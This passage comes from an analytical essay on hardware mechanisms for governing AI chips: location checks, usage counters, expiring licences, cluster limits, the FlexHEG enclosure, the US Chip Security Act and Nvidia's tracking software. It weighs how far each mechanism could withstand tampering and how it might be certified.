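where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. However, a smuggler who extracts the key can have another computer in Singapore answer for the chip, so the check works only if the key stays inside. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years.

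**Usage reports** require the chip to count its operations and sign the total. A regulator could then check whether a training run stayed below a legal threshold, such as the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and would need more than 300 years to reach that threshold, so the regulator has to combine reports from thousands of chips without missing any or counting the same work twice. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and link traffic, but Ansari notes that Nvidia designed them for debugging and that firmware can access them.

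**Expiring licences** require a chip to get regular permission to keep working. In the version CNAS describes, the chip uses up its licence as it works, then slows down or stops. James Petrie, who helped develop the FlexHEG design described below, has proposed spreading the check across about 10,000 small security blocks on the chip. Each block generates a random number, accepts only a licence signed for that number, and controls a piece of logic that the chip needs. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

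**Cluster limits** allow fast communication only within a fixed group of chips. One proposal would keep traffic outside the group below 1 gigabyte per second, about 1,800 times slower than the links between Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The owner could still run models or do scientific computing, but could not easily join thousands of chips to train a very large model. Ansari doubts this obstacle will last, because developers are learning to train with much less communication. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and one project synchronised its computers only every 38 minutes.

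These mechanisms have very different hardware requirements. A location check needs one well-protected key, while a cluster limit needs the same rule enforced on every fast link of every chip.

### FlexHEG: a guard inside a sealed box

The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It puts the AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" inside a protective enclosure. The guarantee processor checks instructions and data going to and from the chip, and blocks work that breaks the current rules.

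Davidad, in *flexHEG*, a talk by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple under the name he usually goes by, sets five main requirements:

- The owner can trust the device not to reveal or alter the owner's data, whatever firmware it later receives.
- The device works without sending anything out, for example behind a data diode.
- A governing authority can block certain computations, even if the owner has secret help from a foreign government.
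- The authority can block only what its published policies cover.
- The authority can update policies quickly, perhaps every ten minutes, through a cryptographic procedure such as a vote among governments. It can also permanently rule out some future policies.

The design has six components: a perimeter with sensors, a source of noise to mask leaks, a mechanism that disables the chip after tampering, the guarantee processor, a channel for receiving signed rules, and encrypted links to other chips. The disabling mechanism would derive the memory's decryption key from tiny physical irregularities in the chip, with fuses buried between them. Cutting through this structure would destroy the key.

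The first and third requirements assume different attackers. For data privacy, the owner is the customer and the authority is a possible attacker, but for blocking computations, the owner is the attacker. A vendor would need one or two security targets to cover both cases. A data diode is easier, because the owner also wants it to work and so has good reason to protect it as its certificate assumes.

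The second requirement makes location checks harder. Davidad suggests that satellites could broadcast signed signals, which the chip would receive without replying. But an owner could relay the signals from a permitted place, and the chip could detect the extra milliseconds of delay only if it had an accurate clock that the owner couldn't adjust.

FlexHEG has not got far beyond a prototype. According to the forecasting essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early version that month, but none was active when the essay appeared in early 2026. Two start-ups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, were then working on physical protection for AI servers.

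### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

American law is heading towards location checks, with much weaker demands on the hardware. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable".

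The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would also count. An exporter might therefore comply without changing the chip. The requirement also sets no standard for resistance to tampering. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice rather than periodic. The Malaysian case supports this, since the smuggler needed the chips in place only while inspectors were looking.

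By 4 December 2026 the act was close to passing but not yet law. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the other two would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

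The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the required tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act, recalls Nvidia's staff telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not put this in writing. Foster's account is about locating chips, so it is not evidence that the tracking would survive an attack by the owner.

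On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

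Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and supports location audits by the Commerce Department, and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites. PostToday's Thai report *NVIDIA เตรียมปรับข้อบังคับชิป พร้อมติดตามตำแหน่งจากระยะไกล* (2026) adds that Nvidia is preparing a remote shut-off, but other coverage of the announcement does not mention one.

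Customers install Fleet Intelligence on servers they control, and it doesn't make the GPU harder to open or alter. It can still be useful, because if a provider's chips stop reporting, Nvidia has a reason to send an inspector.

### Proof, resistance or evidence?

People who write about governance chips use "tamper-proof" more loosely than a certifier would. The table compares their wording with the four terms for tampering.

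| Source | Words | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | "very difficult to tamper with (tamper-proof)" | Tamper-resistant |
| Ansari, describing FlexHEG | A "tamper-proof enclosure" that wipes secrets when someone breaks in | Tamper-responding |
| Davidad | After a physical attack, the device "should fail bricked" | Tamper-responding |
| O’Gara and colleagues | "Robust anti-tamper techniques" are an open challenge | Tamper-resistant |
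| CNAS | Existing mechanisms "must be significantly hardened" | Tamper-resistant |
| Ansari, on the right goal | "tamper-evident assurance" | Tamper-evident |

None of these sources promises a chip that is literally tamper-proof, meaning that nobody could ever alter it. Davidad concedes that an owner can always crush a machine or slice it open, and asks only that it be useless afterwards. FlexHEG's designers, whom Ansari quotes, are confident that some version is feasible, but write that "early versions may need to compromise on security" and that strong physical protection could take several years.

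### Davidad's argument from verified software

Davidad is optimistic partly because of HACMS, a DARPA programme that tested seL4 on a drone and a helicopter. Davidad thinks it showed that engineers can build systems "completely free of exploitable bugs in the software domain", and argues that if attacker and defender are both as capable as possible, "the defender just wins". The remaining work includes adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them, which Davidad expects AI to make much cheaper.

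The HACMS trials support only a narrower claim about isolation between components, and modern GPUs still lack a complete public specification to prove their drivers against. The argument is fairly strong for a small program that only checks licences, because its specification can be short and AI agents have already proved much larger programs correct. If the proof holds, an owner has to attack the hardware to get past the licence check.

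Davidad considers protection against physical and electromagnetic attacks "less clearly possible" but still expects it to work, because a signal has to cross the device's surface to escape and weakens with distance. Designers could therefore list every channel and mask each one with noise.

Noise is a limited defence because an attacker can repeat a measurement *n* times and average the results, which reduces random noise by a factor of √*n*. If the designer makes the noise ten times stronger, the attacker needs 100 times as many measurements, which an owner with years to spare may be able to collect. Designers can change the secret often so that the attacker never gets enough measurements of the same one.

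A complete list of channels wouldn't be enough either, since laboratories already test smart cards for electromagnetic leaks and still missed EUCLEAK.

### Which parts could reach EAL6 or EAL7?

No vendor has put a governance chip through a Common Criteria evaluation, so the matches below are inferences from products that have reached the top assurance levels.

| Mechanism | Possible target of evaluation | Part that could reach EAL6 or EAL7 | What stays outside |
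|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Key storage, random-number generator and signing code | All of it | The accelerator, the network and the servers that measure delay |
| Usage report | Counters, signing processor and the path between them | Signing processor and counter logic | Arithmetic units, drivers, memory and all other chips |
| Expiring licence | Licence check, allowance counter and cut-off switch | Licence check and counter | The rest of the chip, its power supply and the licence issuer |
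| Cluster limit | Link controllers, keys and list of permitted partners | The rule that decides who gets a fast link | Cables, switches, the ordinary network and new training methods |
| FlexHEG | Guarantee processor, its firmware and the enclosure | Processor logic and the core of the firmware | Accelerator, memory, cooling and data centre |

**The location check** is closest to existing products. Chip makers routinely get EAL6 certification for secure elements that keep a key and sign messages. But if the secure element is a separate part, a smuggler can leave it in Singapore and send the accelerator to China. The designer has to tie the two together, for example by putting the key on the accelerator so that it can't start without the key. The evaluation then has to cover part of the start-up firmware, and the vendor has to repeat the attack testing for each new accelerator because the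 physical layout changes.

**The usage report** relies on a counter that must go up with every operation and never go down. Engineers could prove that the counter's logic follows this rule, but checking that every arithmetic unit reports to the counter is harder because it means examining much of the accelerator. Even a perfect count on one chip doesn't reveal how many other chips worked on the same model.

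**The expiring licence** lends itself best to mathematics. Let *a*ₜ be the chip's remaining allowance at time *t*, *g*ₜ the amount that a valid licence adds, and *w*ₜ the work the chip does. The rules are

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ + *g*ₜ − *w*ₜ and *w*ₜ ≤ *a*ₜ

The first rule concerns only the security block. Each of Petrie's blocks has fewer transistors than the small processor that Hickey designed, and one proof would cover all 10,000 copies, so EAL7 looks possible for the block's logic. The second rule, that the chip never does more work than its allowance permits, also depends on the accelerator. The owner could break this rule by finding a way to run the arithmetic units without the block, and the block's certificate would not cover that.

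Petrie's blocks have another advantage in that they only check signatures, which requires no secret key. An attack like EUCLEAK would therefore find no secret key to extract from them. The owner has to disrupt the check instead. A voltage glitch of the kind that unlocked Nvidia's CMP 170HX might do this, and a proof of the block's logic would not rule it out. The owner might also make the random-number generator repeat an earlier output, so that an old licence works again. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block a tight budget once designers add protection against such attacks. The issuer's signing key is also a risk, because anyone who steals it can license every chip.

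The cluster limit is essentially one rule about who may use a fast link, and a model checker could probably prove that a single link controller enforces it. But certifying the controller can't establish that a slower connection is too slow for training, because that depends on what AI developers invent next.

FlexHEG would need the largest evaluation target. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider firmware, software and the guarantee processor's logic good candidates for checking after the fact, and suggest open-source components such as seL4 and OpenTitan. They write that physical defences are "much less amenable to formal verification", and expect that existing ones may not be good enough for agreements between states.

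FlexHEG's flexibility also limits what a certificate could cover. The authority may change the rules every ten minutes, so a laboratory could evaluate the engine that applies them but not each new rule. Some rules, such as "no licence, no computation", are easy to state exactly, but others are not. One of Davidad's examples would require safety tests when a developer trains a model on biological sequences, and nobody has a mathematical definition that covers every way to encode such data.

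Parts of a governance chip would be easier to certify under Europe's EUCC scheme than the whole. A signing chip resembles a smart card, and an enclosure with sensors resembles the devices in the scheme's domain for security boxes. The vendor of a complete accelerator with built-in enforcement would probably need an exception before certification at AVA_VAN.5. A buyer could end up with two good certificates but no evaluation of the connection between the two parts, the same problem that led the NSA to drop its separation-kernel profile.

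### Why Ansari prefers tamper evidence

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Most of the mechanisms that are ready now, such as cloud billing records, physical inspections and export controls, don't need special chips. On-chip counting, hardware off-switches and FlexHEG all still need research and development. The ratings are based on one author's reading of published work, not a survey of engineers, and Ansari notes that chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further along in secret.

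The case for tamper evidence rests on who would attack:

- **Companies** that want to avoid rules would mostly try software, for example modified firmware or disguised workloads. Signed firmware and secure start-up can stop much of this today.
- **Well-resourced groups** outside government could also measure power use or disturb the voltage.
- **States** could edit circuits with ion beams, but only one chip at a time. Ansari worries more that a state could insert a backdoor during design or manufacture, which would affect the whole production run.

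Ansari argues that for companies and groups, breaking the rules only has to cost more than following them. For states, the aim should be to make attacks leave traces, as in the inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that countries don't divert nuclear material.

Simple probability supports this approach. Suppose a share *f* of the registered chips has been altered and inspectors open *n* chips at random. The chance that they find at least one altered chip is about

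1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of chips altered | 50 chips inspected | 300 chips inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

A modest inspection will almost certainly catch a state that has altered 1,000 of its 10,000 chips. It will probably miss one that has altered only ten, but ten chips are of little use for training a leading model. Both estimates are based on inspectors recognising every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, inspecting 300 chips gives a 78% chance of catching a state that has altered 1% of its chips.

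Inspectors can only sample chips they know about. Aarne and Petrie list three ways to cheat: altering devices inside a known data centre, moving them to a secret one, and compromising the factory. Sampling works well against the first. The authorities would need a register of chips and help from intelligence agencies to find secret data centres. A backdoor added at the factory leaves no broken seal, so inspectors would need to compare samples with the design.

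### Will the hardware arrive in time?

Ansari expects the most important mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough new chips to replace old ones. Counting from April 2026, that process would end between late 2031 and 2034 at the earliest. The United States and its allies can demand new features only while they dominate advanced chip manufacturing, and Ansari estimates that this leverage could erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one.

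*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that fully tamper-proof chips could be in wide use between 2032 and 2037, and that tamper-evident parts added to existing servers, with occasional inspections, could be in use between 2029 and 2033. The essay presents these dates as feasible rather than likely because they assume ample funding and cooperative chip makers.

The two forecasts are not fully independent, because both draw on estimates from a January 2024 CNAS report. Neither is based on attacks against an actual prototype. The earlier dates for tamper evidence are the more reliable part, since seals and inspections already exist in other fields.

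### The case for pessimism and the replies

A hostile state is a stronger attacker than any certificate covers, and it has much to gain from breaking the chip's protections. At $30,000 each, 10,000 chips cost $300 million, so even an attack costing $52 million in total adds only about a sixth to the price. That expense alone won't deter a government that cannot buy unrestricted chips.

Proponents reply that attacking thousands of chips would be hard to hide as well as expensive. Trained technicians would have to open the boards one by one in a laboratory, and any of them could reveal the operation. This is a good argument against attacks that need work on each chip. It fails if the attacker finds a flaw in the firmware or steals a key that works on every chip, because nobody then has to open a board. The argument therefore depends on each chip having its own secret.

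Short product cycles make hardware harder to certify. Nvidia introduces a new data centre architecture every one to two years, and an evaluation at a high assurance level could take a large part of that time. Aarne and Petrie add that commercial chip makers compromise on security testing in their hurry to release products. A small root of trust that stays the same across several generations would help, because the vendor could reuse its evaluation. But the connection between the root of trust and the accelerator changes with each generation, and it is one of the places an owner would attack.

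Nothing as large as an accelerator is certified at the top levels. The usual reply is that verifying a small root of trust is enough. This is largely true for a location check, which only has to show that a particular chip answered from a particular place. It is only partly true for a licence, because the accelerator must also be unable to work without the root of trust.

Imperfect hardware can delay attackers, as the roughly five years before owners unlocked Nvidia's CMP 170HX suggest. If a chip is useful for five years and an attack takes two years to develop, the attacker loses 40% of the chip's useful life. Designers can't count on as long a delay for the next generation, because the same method may work on it too.

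On balance, the replies are convincing for hardware that detects violations but much less so for hardware that has to prevent them. A detection system can tolerate some successful attacks as long as it notices large ones. If an off-switch fails on 10,000 chips, finding out later does not undo the failure.

### Smugglers, companies and rival states

**Catching smugglers** requires the least from the hardware. Each chip needs its own key, which should be hard to extract, and a regular location check. If a group of chips stops answering, that also points to the reseller who last had them. For this reason, CNAS recommends that the US government start with country-level location checks and fund research on the rest. A secure element at EAL6 would be more than enough for the key, and Nvidia's software is a reasonable start. The state behind a smuggler may be able to defeat the check on chips it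 already has, but it can't easily hide that they are missing.

**Deterring companies** depends mostly on the law. A company that cheats in a country with working courts risks fines, lost licences and being reported by its employees, so the hardware only has to make cheating risky. Tamper-evident seals, signed usage reports and random inspections would probably be enough. Where companies rent their chips, cloud providers already have records of how much each customer uses. Relying on current chips for more than this would be risky, because their security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", according to the research institute RAND, which Ansari quotes.

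Verifying a treaty between rival states is the hardest case, because each side has to trust hardware that the other side's engineers may have designed or may be attacking. Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to divide the work. Two blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors gave different results. One bloc's enclosure could go inside the other's. Or each bloc could build the enclosures for its rival's chips, so that both have a reason to build them well. As an example of an added cost that would not make the proposal unworkable, they give an increase in overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

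These arrangements protect against a hidden backdoor but not against a flaw that both sides overlook. They also need political consent. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese officials objected in July 2026 to the US plan to write chip controls into the defence bill. China would find a remote off-switch under American control even harder to accept. Davidad proposes requiring several governments to approve each new rule, though that makes the approval keys an attractive target.

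Inspections would make a treaty much less dependent on perfect hardware, because tamper-evident chips would be enough. But rival states may refuse to let each other's inspectors into their most sensitive data centres. The hardware would then have to withstand a state's attacks for years with no one checking it, which no certificate at any level covers.
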